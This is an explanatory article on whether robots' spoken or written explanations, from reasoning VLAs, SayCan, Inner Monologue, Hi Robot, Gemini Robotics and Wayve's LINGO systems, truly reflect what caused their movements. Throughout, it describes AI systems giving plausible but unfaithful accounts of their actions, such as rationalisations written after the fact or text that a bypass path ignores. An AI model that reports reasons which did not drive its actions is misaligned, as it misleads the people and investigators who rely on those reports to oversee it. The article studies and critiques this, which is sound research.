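# Do robots' spoken explanations reflect what actually drove their actions?

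## What it means for an explanation to be true of an action

Many robots and self-driving cars now use a language model, a neural network that generates text, to describe in speech or writing what they are doing and why. Often a different component, or a different path through the same network, produces the movement. The words and the movement can therefore have different causes, and an explanation that fits the movement perfectly may be unrelated to what caused it.

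A robot's *policy* is the component that turns sensor readings, and any instruction, into movement. A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and language as input and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, a survey by Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), reserves the name for systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes systems that only pick from a set of ready-made skills. *Stated reasoning* is the text a robot produces before, during or after a movement about what it sees, what it intends and why. Papers often call the text that comes before the movement "chain of thought", and a VLA that writes such text is a reasoning VLA.

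### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a delivery robot halts on a pavement and its speaker plays the sentence "I stopped because of the pedestrian."

If there was a pedestrian, the robot's sentence is *grounded*, meaning that it describes the scene correctly. If the robot stopped, the sentence and the motion have *coherence*, meaning that the announced action matches the performed one. A bystander's video could settle both points.

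It is much harder to determine whether the pedestrian made the robot stop. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what produced the action. If the policy braked for a dark puddle while a pedestrian happened to be walking past it, everything the bystander can see supports the explanation, but the explanation is wrong about why the robot stopped. The opposite error occurs when the vision system mistakes a cardboard cut-out for a person and the policy brakes because of it, which makes the explanation faithful but ungrounded. An engineer would much rather have that error, because it shows which part failed.

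Finally, an explanation can be *plausible*, which *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines as being convincing about a model's output, regardless of whether the output was correct or the explanation faithful. The sentence about the pedestrian is plausible, partly because it gives the robot a purpose. In an experiment in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), people wrote explanations of short driving clips. Raters found the explanations more satisfying when the prompt had asked for purposes than when it had steered the writers away from them, and it made no difference whether the writers were explaining a human driver or an autonomous vehicle.

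### Text can help without being faithful

Engineers often add stated reasoning because it makes the robot perform better, which has little to do with explanation. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call such reasoning functional and distinguish it from faithful reasoning. In plainer terms, text is *useful* if producing it, or learning to produce it, improves the robot's performance.

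Learning to produce reasoning text may improve a robot's performance even if it writes none while acting. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained VLAs on recorded robot movements together with written plans, subtasks and object positions. One version wrote out its reasoning before each movement and succeeded in 90.8% of trials on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Another version, trained with the reasoning left out of some examples, wrote nothing during the test and succeeded in 89.4%. Both clearly beat a VLA trained without the reasoning text. Since the second version generated no text that could steer the arm, most of the benefit on this benchmark came from what the network learned in training. Extra computation doesn't explain the benefit either, since performance fell by 3.8% on average when the researchers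 padded the input with meaningless tokens.

On a physical arm with more varied tasks, writing the text did help. With the text switched off, the same kind of policy picked up wrong objects or ran into obstacles. This is some evidence that the words guided the movement, but it doesn't show that the reason given for a particular movement was what caused it.

### The bypass path

A small piece of probability makes the problem precise. Foutter and colleagues write a reasoning policy as a product of two steps, which in words is:

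p(action, text | observation) = p(text | observation) × p(action | text, observation)

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability that the network outputs this text and this action together, given its sensor readings. The first factor on the right covers writing the text from the observation, and the second covers choosing the action once the text is written. The equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability and would hold for any network that outputs both text and actions, so we cannot judge faithfulness from it alone.

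The observation appears again in the second factor. After the network has written "pedestrian ahead, stop", it still has the camera image and may compute the braking from that alone. A *bypass path* is any route by which sensor data reach the movement without passing through the stated reasoning. If training leads the network to ignore its own text completely, the second factor reduces to p(action | observation), and the text only comments on the action without influencing it.

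At the opposite extreme, the text fully mediates the action. The second factor would then be p(action | text), which doesn't depend directly on the observation. Foutter and colleagues describe this for a car whose text has three stages: a description of the scene, a justification, and a named manoeuvre such as "lane keeping" or "turn right". Each stage may depend only on the stage before it, and the car's path only on the named manoeuvre. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, because there can be "no residual channel" through which the camera image restores the original plan.

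That is a very strong demand. The car's action in this work is a series of waypoints, each with a forward position, a sideways position and a heading, and the words "turn right" don't specify those numbers for a particular junction. Similarly, saying that a robot arm is reaching for a cup doesn't specify its movement to the centimetre. Designers therefore have a good reason to leave the image in the second factor, and the existence of a path from image to action that bypasses the text is only weak evidence against an explanation. "Because of the pedestrian" can still be true if the text determines whether the car stops and the image determines exactly where. If the image determines both, the text had no part in the decision.

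Mediation, where the text helps cause the action, is also distinct from faithfulness, where the text correctly names the cause. In an example from Foutter and colleagues, a fallen tree blocks the lane, the policy writes that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line permits crossing, and the car changes lanes. They argue that if the reasoning is faithful, the car should go straight on once the tree is gone. But a network that ignored its text and steered from the image would also pass this test, so passing shows only that the tree affected the action, not that writing about it did. Text written after an action cannot have caused it but may still correctly name what did. Text that does drive the action may have an unreported cause, as when a puddle leads the network to write "pedestrian" and the word triggers the brakes.

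Agreement between text and action also does not show that the text drove the action. Foutter and colleagues prove that, assuming a perfect judge of consistency, a fully mediated policy must produce text that is consistent from scene to movement. The converse is false because a policy can write perfectly consistent text and compute its movement without using it. Their trained critic, Pinocchio, can therefore reject bad explanations but cannot confirm that an explanation drove the movement.

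Research on text-only language models offers terms for the cases between the two extremes. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the written steps as a mediator and distinguishes the direct effect of a problem on the answer from the indirect effect that runs through the steps. In a robot, the direct effect is the input's influence on the action that bypasses the text. Measuring it requires an intervention, such as altering the text while keeping the camera image the same. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports that a simulated arm responds to such changes.

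*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) sorts the possible arrangements into four:

- In a causal chain, the instruction shapes the written steps and only the steps determine the answer.
- In a common-cause structure, the instruction affects the steps and the answer separately.
- With full connection, the instruction and the steps both affect the answer.
- In isolation, neither does.

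A model's written steps can determine its answer on one task but not on a similar one. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) put random content into the written steps of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at addition. A misleading hint in the instruction lowered addition accuracy to 82.6%. The paper classes the multiplication result as a causal chain and the addition result as a common cause, where the steps only explain an answer the model reached some other way. Plausibly, GPT-4 needed the steps to multiply but not to add. If robots are similar, their stated reasoning would be least informative about the movements that are easiest for a policy, though arithmetic is very different from motor control.

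### People, cars and the two kinds of explanation

Psychologists found this problem in people long before it arose with robots. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People favoured the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but no one gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked directly.

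Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons report what they judge to be a plausible cause, rather than finding the real one by introspection. On this account, people will be right when the real cause is easy to notice and is the sort of thing that usually has that effect, so a correct report doesn't prove that they introspected. Likewise, because robots usually stop for pedestrians, a text generator with no connection to the brakes could name the pedestrian as the robot's reason for stopping and be right most of the time.

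Later evidence about people is less bleak. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, and then asked how heavily they had weighed each attribute. The average correlation between these answers and the weights inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes, and 0.57 with films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy did worse than the person who had made them. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also raises a philosophical objection to the older result, arguing that the stocking study tested whether people know the psychological causes of a decision process, which is different from knowing the process itself.

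The comparison with observers suggests that we can reasonably judge a robot's account of its action against the guess of someone who watched the video. If the account is no better than that guess, it could have been produced without any information from inside the robot.

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) distinguished *introspective explanations*, which are based on the system's internal state, from *rationalisations*, which justify its behaviour after the fact. They built systems that produced each kind. One network, the controller, turned dashcam images into acceleration and change of course. It used an attention map, a set of weights over regions of the image that shows which regions could influence the output. A second network wrote the explanation. In the introspective versions, they tied this network's attention to the controller's,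 either by sharing one map or by penalising differences between two. The rationalising version received the controller's output, but its attention was not tied to the controller's. In one clip, the controller attended to a vehicle ahead, and the introspective versions produced "because the car in front is moving slowly". The rationalising version missed that vehicle and produced "because it's turning to the right".

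The link between explanation and action is weaker than the word "introspective" suggests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a region can receive attention without affecting the controller, and they left filtering out such regions to future work. The training sentences also came from paid annotators, who wrote them while watching videos of human drivers and imagining themselves as driving instructors, so even the introspective versions were trained on rationalisations. Reasoning VLAs have a similar problem, since according to Chen and colleagues, developers typically get their training text by having other AI models annotate recorded robot movements.

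Human judges barely distinguished between the two kinds. They accepted 64.0% of the rationalisations as correct, compared with 62.4% of the explanations from the shared map and 66.0% of those from the two matched maps. The highest and lowest rates differ by nine of the 250 clips.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language-processing software, explain why ratings like these can't show whether an explanation is true. They define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by reading an explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg note in particular that training a separate component to write explanations from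 human examples favours plausibility and doesn't guarantee faithfulness. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather judge how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, which is probably the only kind of test a robot could pass.

Whether an explanation is true of an action depends first on how the robot's builders connect words to motion, and there are three main designs. A language model can choose the next skill from a fixed list for a separate policy to carry out. A controller can move the machine while another component produces the explanation, as in Kim and colleagues' car. Or a single model can write its reasoning and then generate the movement, with both the text and the camera image available to it.

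## When language chooses the next step: SayCan, Inner Monologue and their successors

The simplest of the three designs gives the robot a fixed list of named skills and uses a language model to help choose the next one. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) cites Google's SayCan as an early example. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of SayCan on a one-armed wheeled robot, first in a mock office kitchen and then in the real one. Each skill, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table", has a name, a policy that performs it, and an *affordance score*, which estimates how likely the skill is to succeed in the robot's current situation.

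### How SayCan picks a skill

A person gives an instruction, such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" SayCan then runs a loop:

1. The language model receives the instruction as one side of a dialogue in which the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." The model doesn't write the answer freely. It assigns each skill's name a probability of coming next.
2. A separate function gives each skill its affordance score. For picking things up, this is a value function, a network that takes the camera image and the skill's name. Ahn and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its output therefore tracks the chance of success.
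3. The system multiplies the two numbers for each skill and selects the skill with the largest product.
4. That skill's policy moves the robot. The system adds the skill's name to the robot's side of the dialogue and starts again, until the winning entry is "done".

In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

p(skill advances the instruction) ∝ p(skill's name | instruction) × p(skill succeeds | situation)

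The multiplication assumes that a skill that succeeds advances the instruction with the probability the language model assigned to the skill's name, and that a skill that fails never advances it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The drink is on the floor and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
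| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

If all the other skills share the remaining 0.1 of the language model's probability, none of their products can exceed 0.1. The robot goes to find a sponge, although the language model gave "pick up the sponge" twice the probability of "find a sponge".

Suppose the robot announces, "I am looking for a sponge because you spilled your drink." The spill did contribute to the choice, since a request for an apple would have led to different scores. But given the spill, the language model scored picking up the sponge even higher than looking for one. The robot chose to look because picking up the sponge had an affordance score of only 0.1. If someone puts a sponge in front of the robot and that score rises to 0.9, the product for picking it up becomes 0.54 and the robot picks it up. The instruction, the language model's scores and the stated reason are all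 the same as before. An explanation that cites only the spill therefore leaves out the affordance score, which decided between the two skills.

Asking the language model for the missing factor wouldn't help. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that uses the same kitchen robot, notes that the affordance functions "do not communicate back to the language model". The model receives only the name of the winning skill, which the system writes into the robot's side of the dialogue as if the model had ranked it first. Any reason the model then gave would be a guess from the text.

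The affordance scores, which the robot doesn't mention, changed the plan for at least 17% of the 101 instructions tested. When Ahn and colleagues removed the scores and let the language model choose alone, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The scores probably changed more plans than that, because this comparison misses cases where the two plans differed but were both right or both wrong. The drop was much larger, from 64% to 18%, for 11 instructions whose right answer depended on the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can it had to put down.

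A robot could also read out its affordance scores, but they are cruder than the word "probability" suggests. For picking up, SayCan treats any raw value below 0.2 as zero and any above 0.5 as one, limits that Ahn and colleagues set by experiment. For putting down, the score is always 1.0, because they found that the language model alone was enough to order placing after picking. The pick-up score also comes from a different network than the one that moves the arm. The score comes from a value function trained by reinforcement learning, but the arm runs a policy that was trained to imitate human demonstrations and succeeded more often. So a robot that said "I can pick this up" would be reporting one network's estimate about a skill that another network performs.

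Ahn and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model writes an explanation before it scores the skills. When a person asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, the model wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the system added this sentence to the prompt for the scoring step. The explanation can therefore influence which skill is chosen, and adding it improved SayCan's previously weak handling of requests containing "not" or "without". However, it affects only the language model's score, which is multiplied by the value function's score. If the value function gives picking up the lime soda a low score because there is none to pick up, the robot may still choose a different skill.

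### Choosing correctly and doing it

Ahn and colleagues measured planning and execution separately. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil the instruction, and three judged from video whether the robot had fulfilled it. In both cases two of the three had to agree. The 2022 figures are out of date as a measure of what robots can do, but the gap between planning and execution is still instructive.

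| Test | Correct plan | Instruction completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen, 101 instructions | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, 101 instructions | 81% | 60% |
| Drawer tasks, 21 trials | 100% | 33% |

In the drawer tasks, the clearest case, every plan was correct but two thirds of the attempts failed, mostly because the arm didn't open the drawer wide enough or didn't close it fully. Even when the drawer didn't open far enough, the step "open the drawer" correctly named the skill that was running.

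SayCan also had few ways to detect such a failure. Its affordance score for drawers used a simple rule that counted every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. After a failed attempt, the system still added "open the drawer" to its list of steps and moved on. The list would then look like a complete and sensible account of a task that the robot hadn't done.

### Feeding the results back as text

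Inner Monologue addresses this by turning observations into sentences and inserting them into the language model's prompt. Huang and colleagues used three sources:

- A success detector compares the camera images from before and after a skill and adds a line such as "success: no".
- A scene description lists the objects in view.
- A person answers questions that the language model asks, or volunteers a correction.

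In the kitchen, Huang and colleagues ran 120 trials, and in many of them people deliberately made skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the instructions. Adding the success detector raised the rate to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. These are completion rates, so they are comparable to the right-hand column above, not to the planning scores. Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer planning failures, which makes sense because the feedback did not improve the arm's skills. With deliberate interference, SayCan completed none of the drawer tasks, while both versions with feedback completed 44.4%, largely by trying again.

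This gives the words much more influence over what the robot does. In one tabletop trial, the robot failed to lift a purple block that the experimenters had made too heavy. A person typed that the block was too heavy, and the language model's next step was to find a lighter one. "Because the purple block is too heavy" would be close to a faithful explanation of that step, since the typed sentence was the planner's only information about the block's weight.

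The drawback is that any error in the sentences the robot receives carries over into its explanations. If the success detector wrongly reports that the gripper is holding a can, the robot sets off to deliver it and explains, "I have picked up the can, so I am bringing it to you." That explanation accurately reflects the robot's planning, even though the robot isn't holding the can. If the detector wrongly reports failure, the robot repeats a step it has already finished, and it can again state exactly why.

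Huang and colleagues limited such errors in the kitchen by having people watch through the robot's camera and list the objects. They also tested two automatic object detectors on ten kitchen episodes. ViLD missed 28% of the objects. MDETR missed fewer, but only 39.6% of its detections were correct, so a robot that relied on it would have made plans involving many objects that weren't there. The kitchen robot's narration was therefore accurate partly because people identified the objects for it.

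Huang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes ignored even accurate feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't in the scene. A line of feedback in the robot's log is therefore evidence that the planner had the information, but not necessarily that it used it.

### What a plan can and can't explain

Someone who asks a robot like this why it did something may want to know which skill it chose, why it chose that skill, or why its arm moved as it did. The plan is much more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

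The announcement always names the skill the robot selected, because the system uses the words "find a sponge" as the label to select the policy. (Some self-driving systems get a similar guarantee by having a fixed motion model execute the stated decision.) As the drawers example showed, the guarantee covers only the selection, not the result.

The plan gives only part of the reason for the choice. Its text includes the instruction and the earlier steps, and Inner Monologue adds the feedback, but it leaves out the affordance scores and whatever inside the language model made one skill name more probable than another.

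The plan doesn't describe the movement itself. SayCan converts the skill's name into a list of numbers and passes it, with the camera image, to a policy trained on 68,000 demonstrations by human operators and 12,000 successful attempts by robots. This policy controls the hand's position and angle, the gripper, and the motion of the base. If the arm knocks over a cup on its way to the sponge, no sentence in the system explains why it took that path.

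Ahn and colleagues claim that SayCan produces "a fully explainable sequence of steps". That is fair if it means people can read which steps the robot selected. They also built a display that shows the language model's score and the affordance score for each candidate skill side by side. This display explains the choice better than any sentence the language model could write, because it includes both of the scores that SayCan multiplies to choose a skill, but it doesn't explain where either score came from.

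### When the command is free text

Newer systems replace the fixed list with commands in ordinary language. An upper model, usually a vision-language model that takes images and text and outputs text, writes a command, and a VLA carries it out. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, give a common formula for such robots. In simplified form it reads:

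p(action | images, task) = sum over all commands of p(action | current image, command) × p(command | images, task)

The command now takes the place of the stated reasoning in the earlier equation, and the current image can again influence the action through a path that bypasses it. Whether the robot does what the command says depends on how strongly the VLA responds to the words. Engineers could test whether each skill on SayCan's list matched its name, but they can't run that test for every sentence an upper model might write.

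Hu and colleagues had a two-armed robot place fruit on plates of matching colour. When the VLA was given the whole task directly, it placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly. A basic upper model that broke the task into commands raised this to 9, and a carefully designed one raised it to 12. The VLA was the same each time, so the improvement came from the commands it received and their timing. Fifteen fruits is a small sample, but much larger simulated tests showed the same trend.

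In a separate simulated test, Hu and colleagues took a VLA that responded well to commands and trained it further on a single instruction. It became less responsive to other wording, and the whole system's success rate fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A robot with this VLA could accurately announce the upper model's command but perform a different step, even if the command was sensible and reached the VLA intact.

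The upper model also runs more slowly than the VLA, so each command stays in force while the VLA makes many small movements in response to new images. Hu and colleagues recommend leaving about four to eight seconds between commands if the system uses a fixed timer. The arm can adjust within that time, for example to correct a slipping grip, without a new command from the upper model.

### Hi Robot's two texts

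Physical Intelligence built Hi Robot (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) to hold conversations and do chores such as clearing tables and making sandwiches. An upper network receives camera images and a person's request and writes a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". A VLA then turns the command, the images and the robot's joint positions into movement. The upper network writes a new command every second, or immediately if the person says something.

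It can also write something for the robot to say, usually a confirmation or a clarification. The system sends these words to a speech synthesiser and deletes them from the command before passing it to the VLA, the network that moves the robot.

They will often agree, because one network generates both from the same images and the same request. But this agreement comes from a common cause. If the robot says "Sure, I won't put cheese on it" and then leaves out the cheese, the request probably explains both, and the promise itself need not have done anything. (Since the network writes its output word by word, whichever part it writes first could influence the other.)

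The upper network, like Kim and colleagues' driving system, learned from words written to fit actions that had already taken place. Human operators guided the robots through whole tasks, and the researchers cut the recordings into skills lasting about one to three seconds and labelled them. They then gave the images and label for a skill to another vision-language model, which invented a request that could have led to the skill and a reply from the robot. In one example, the model invented the cheese promise and the lactose-intolerant customer it answers after an operator had already made the sandwich.

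This method is a reasonable way to teach a robot to be polite and responsive, and Shi and colleagues don't present the replies as explanations of the robot's decisions. Their evaluation didn't test the replies. A human evaluator scored whether each command fitted the request and the scene, and how many objects ended up in the right place. A robot that promised to leave out the cheese and then added it would lose marks only for adding the cheese.

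The commands are a better guide than the robot's speech to what the arms will do. When a human expert typed the commands in place of the upper network, the VLA carried them out almost flawlessly, so Shi and colleagues conclude that most failures came from reasoning rather than movement. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, served as the upper network, it sometimes gave nonsensical commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". An engineer who wants to know why Hi Robot did the wrong thing should check the command log before the recording of its speech.

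Hi Robot also lacks anything like SayCan's affordance score. Shi and colleagues note the limitation that its two networks "are not aware of one another's capabilities except through the training examples". The upper network may therefore announce a step without estimating whether the VLA can perform it.

### Gemini Robotics and its makers' claims

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) adds another layer of text by pairing an upper model, which talks to the user and plans, with a VLA that can write out its own reasoning before it moves. In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The upper model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then tells the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this into shorter steps, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and can break those into motions like "move the gripper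 to the left".

The forecast explains why the robot is packing the jacket, but the upper model passes only the instruction to the VLA, so the VLA generates its text without the forecast. That text comes closer to describing the movement than anything in SayCan or Hi Robot. A listener who hears "I'm packing a rain jacket because it will rain in London" learns the upper model's reason for the task but nothing about what guided the gripper.

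The team writes that people can use the VLA's text to inspect the robot's planned actions and predict its next steps, and that "this transparency enhances both human-robot trust and the safety of robot operations". Google DeepMind's product page similarly advertises robots that think before acting, "making their decisions more transparent in natural language". The team describes its support for these benefits as qualitative. In one example, a humanoid drops a water bottle near its left hand, and the next line of text is a plan to pick it up with that hand. The text is readable and up to date, but the VLA also received the camera image and could have produced the same movement from that without using the text. The team measured better progress on multi-step tasks with the text switched on, so the text is at least useful. Whether it makes people trust a robot more is a separate empirical question.

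Splitting the robot into layers does make it more transparent in one way, because engineers can find out which layer failed without having to trust the text. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a total failure rate of 22% on long tasks. Wrong plans or instructions account for 9 points, ending a step too early or too late for 4, and the VLA's failure to complete a step for another 9. In that last group, the upper model's text correctly described the next step but not the movement that failed.

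The newest version appeared on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes an upper model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks with people, plans, and coordinates with a separate VLA. Parada makes no explicit claim about transparency but writes that the system "enables robots to reason through every movement". That is hard to reconcile with how the two models divide the work. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text as the upper model's only output, and Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, write that it "hands off motor execution" to whatever VLA the developer supplies. The upper model calls this VLA as a tool, so the call that starts a movement and the reply to a person are separate outputs, as in Hi Robot, and nothing in this arrangement forces them to match.

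ER 2 can also plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This avoids awkward pauses, but the model's latest reasoning may concern a movement that hasn't started. ER 2 also often misjudges how far along the robot is. When Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five equal stages of completion, it assigned video frames to the correct stage 57.4% of the time, so a spoken progress report based on that judgement would name the wrong stage more than 40% of the time. It did better at identifying the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

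Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a simulated one, and a person controlling the robot remotely. The upper model could give the same instruction and the same reason for it in all three cases.

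## When the explanation is produced beside the controller

In some robots, the explanation has no effect on movement, so replacing every sentence with nonsense would not change how the robot moves. A narration system may generate the explanation from a recording hours later, or a side branch of a driving network may turn the network's internal numbers into sentences that are not used to steer the car.

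Such text can still be right about the cause, just as a doctor can be right about why a patient has a fever.

### Writing from the record

The simplest narrator is a language model that reads a robot's log and answers questions about it. Its explanations depend on what the engineers chose to record. If the log included SayCan's affordance scores, the narrator could correctly explain why the robot went looking for a sponge, which SayCan's own language model couldn't do.

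A neural policy that turns images into movement is harder to narrate, because a log of its inputs and outputs doesn't show which inputs mattered. A narrator that receives a picture of the pavement and a braking command has to guess, much like the rationalising network that Kim and colleagues built for comparison. *VERDI* (2025), a method for training driving models, uses such guesses deliberately. It gives a vision-language model images from six cameras and the path the car took, then prompts it to explain that path. A text encoder converts the explanations into numbers used in training. Because the vision-language model is given the path before it writes the explanation, the explanation will probably fit the path whatever the real reason was.

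### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A narrator can do better if it has information about how the policy behaves in many other situations. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, proposed a way to supply it, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, extended the tests. Their method treats the policy as a black box and works in three steps:

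1. The researchers run the policy, record what it does in each situation, and train a decision tree to copy it. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The training algorithm, DAgger, also lets the tree act, and adds the policy's choices in the resulting situations to the training data.
2. To explain one action, the system follows the tree from the first question to that action and collects the answers along the way, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". This list is the decision path.
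3. A template turns the path into plain sentences and puts them in a prompt, together with a description of the environment and three worked examples. A language model then writes the explanation. The prompt warns it that the policy's choice may not be the best one.

The first step amounts to choosing

tree = the T that minimises the average disagreement between T(s) and policy(s), over visited situations s

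The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the correct explanation of every move. "Search" agents explore all the rooms before doing anything else. "Rescue" agents clear rubble and save victims as they find them. "Fixed" agents follow a set route and ignore rubble and victims.

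Some moves are ambiguous. An engineer going east, for example, may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the agent's strategy. Each figure for the ambiguous moves comes from 20 explanations.

| What GPT-4 received about the agent's behaviour | Rescue, ambiguous moves | Search, ambiguous moves | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision path | 90% | 90% | 80% |
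| Sample of situations and actions | 60% | 0% | 5% |
| Nothing | 70% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros arose because GPT-4 treated an agent in a disaster zone as if it were trying to rescue people. Without the decision path, GPT-4 gave the most plausible reason, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. That reason was often right when the agent happened to behave as expected.

The path was much less helpful for identifying exactly where an agent was going. When Search agents were heading for a distant room, the explanations were right about the strategy (such as "it is exploring") 90% of the time, but right about the particular room (such as "it is going to room (0, 4)") only 25% of the time.

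Giving the language model a decision path reduced hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. In the 2023 tests, hallucinations appeared in 0 to 15% of explanations written from a decision path, depending on the strategy and the type of move. They appeared in 12 to 60% of explanations written without any information about the agent's behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 predict the agent's next move from its own explanation. One result shows why correct predictions may not mean the explanation is right. Given a sample of a Fixed agent's behaviour, GPT-4 predicted 65% of next moves correctly but recognised the strategy in only 5% of cases. It had picked up the agent's north-south pattern without identifying the reason for it.

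### What people made of the explanations

In the 2025 study, 29 participants watched an animation of an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their odds of a correct prediction were roughly 4 to 18 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations written from sampled behaviour, or the bare list of rules, depending on the comparison. Explanations by a human expert worked about as well as the tree-based ones, but the two kinds led to different results in only 16 cases, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

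Participants' preferences did not reliably show which explanations helped them. They showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over the sample-based ones. In interviews, some said they knew a sample-based explanation didn't fit this agent's strategy, but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false information. In the 2023 study of 40 participants, hallucinations made no significant difference to preferences.

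### What a matching tree guarantees

The tree chose the same action as the policy in 83 to 100% of steps in the rescue task, 78% in the video game Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, where an agent walks to a particular object. The system gives an explanation only when the two actions match. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves about a quarter of BabyAI moves unexplained, and these may well include the odd moves that people most want explained.

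When the actions match, we know that the tree's rules lead to the same action as the policy, but not that the policy used those rules. Suppose a delivery robot has a policy that brakes for people, and it has only ever met pedestrians on striped crossings. A tree that checks for stripes on the ground would match the policy in every recorded case. A narrator using this tree would explain, "I stopped because of the stripes," which would be wrong despite the 100% match.

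A match on a single move is even weaker evidence. A BabyAI agent can only turn left, turn right or go forward, so a tree that picked at random would match the policy a third of the time. The system would produce an explanation each time they matched.

The hand-written agents also made the test easier than a real robot would. Zhang and colleagues built their trees from facts about rooms, rubble and victims, and they acknowledge that the method can't take camera images as input. To use it on a VLA, someone would first have to convert the images into a list of facts. A cause missing from that list, such as glare on a wet floor, couldn't appear in an explanation. The researchers also expect the method to suit statements like "the robot went to the kitchen" better than descriptions of detailed motion.

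Even with a perfect tree, the explanation can be wrong because the language model can misinterpret the path. The trees for the Fixed agents matched the agents in 100% of steps, but GPT-4 missed the strategy in a fifth of its explanations.

Zhang and colleagues concede that no after-the-fact method can guarantee an account of the "actual decision making process". They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, like the rough theories people have about their pets. I think this is right for a passer-by who wants to know whether the robot will stop. It isn't enough for an accident investigator, because the explanation about stripes would have worked well until someone stepped out where there was no crossing.

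An engineer could separate the two causes by showing the robot a pedestrian on plain tarmac, then an empty crossing. If the policy brakes only for the pedestrian, the tree based on stripes is wrong, and training it on the new cases would favour a different question. DAgger does a little of this by accident, because it records the policy's actions in situations the policy might not have reached by itself, but it doesn't deliberately separate causes that usually occur together. If a tree kept matching the policy through many such changes, that would be good evidence of what the policy responds to, even though the tree's builders never looked inside the policy.

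A narrator outside the controller can be right about what caused a robot's action, as a good observer can be right about why a person acted. But it lacks privileged access, meaning information about the decision that a careful observer couldn't get. Its explanation is a hypothesis with no more authority than that observer's until someone tests it.

The same is true of answers to follow-up questions. The 2023 system let people ask what the agent would have done if some feature of the scene had been different. The language model answered without rerunning the policy, so its answers were predictions. They are useful because an engineer can test them by setting up the altered scene and seeing what the policy does.

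### A commentator and a driver

Commentary in self-driving cars raises the same problem. In September 2023, the British self-driving company Wayve introduced LINGO-1, which could comment on a drive or answer questions about the scene. It learned partly from recordings of expert drivers describing what they were doing. LINGO-1 didn't control the car, so if it said the car was slowing for a cyclist, it could be correct, but it had to infer from outside what had made the driving model slow the car.

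LINGO-2, which Wayve introduced in April 2024, did drive the car. A vision network processed the camera images, and a language model used its output, along with information such as the route and current speed, to produce both a path and a commentary. In simulation, written instructions such as "turn left" could also change what the car did.

This difference matters because words could now influence the car's movement. But the instructions were an input and the commentary was an output, so a car that obeys "turn left" doesn't show that its own sentence about a cyclist affected its braking. Putting driving and commentary in one network makes it more likely that they use the same information, but the commentary affects the path only if the path is computed from it.

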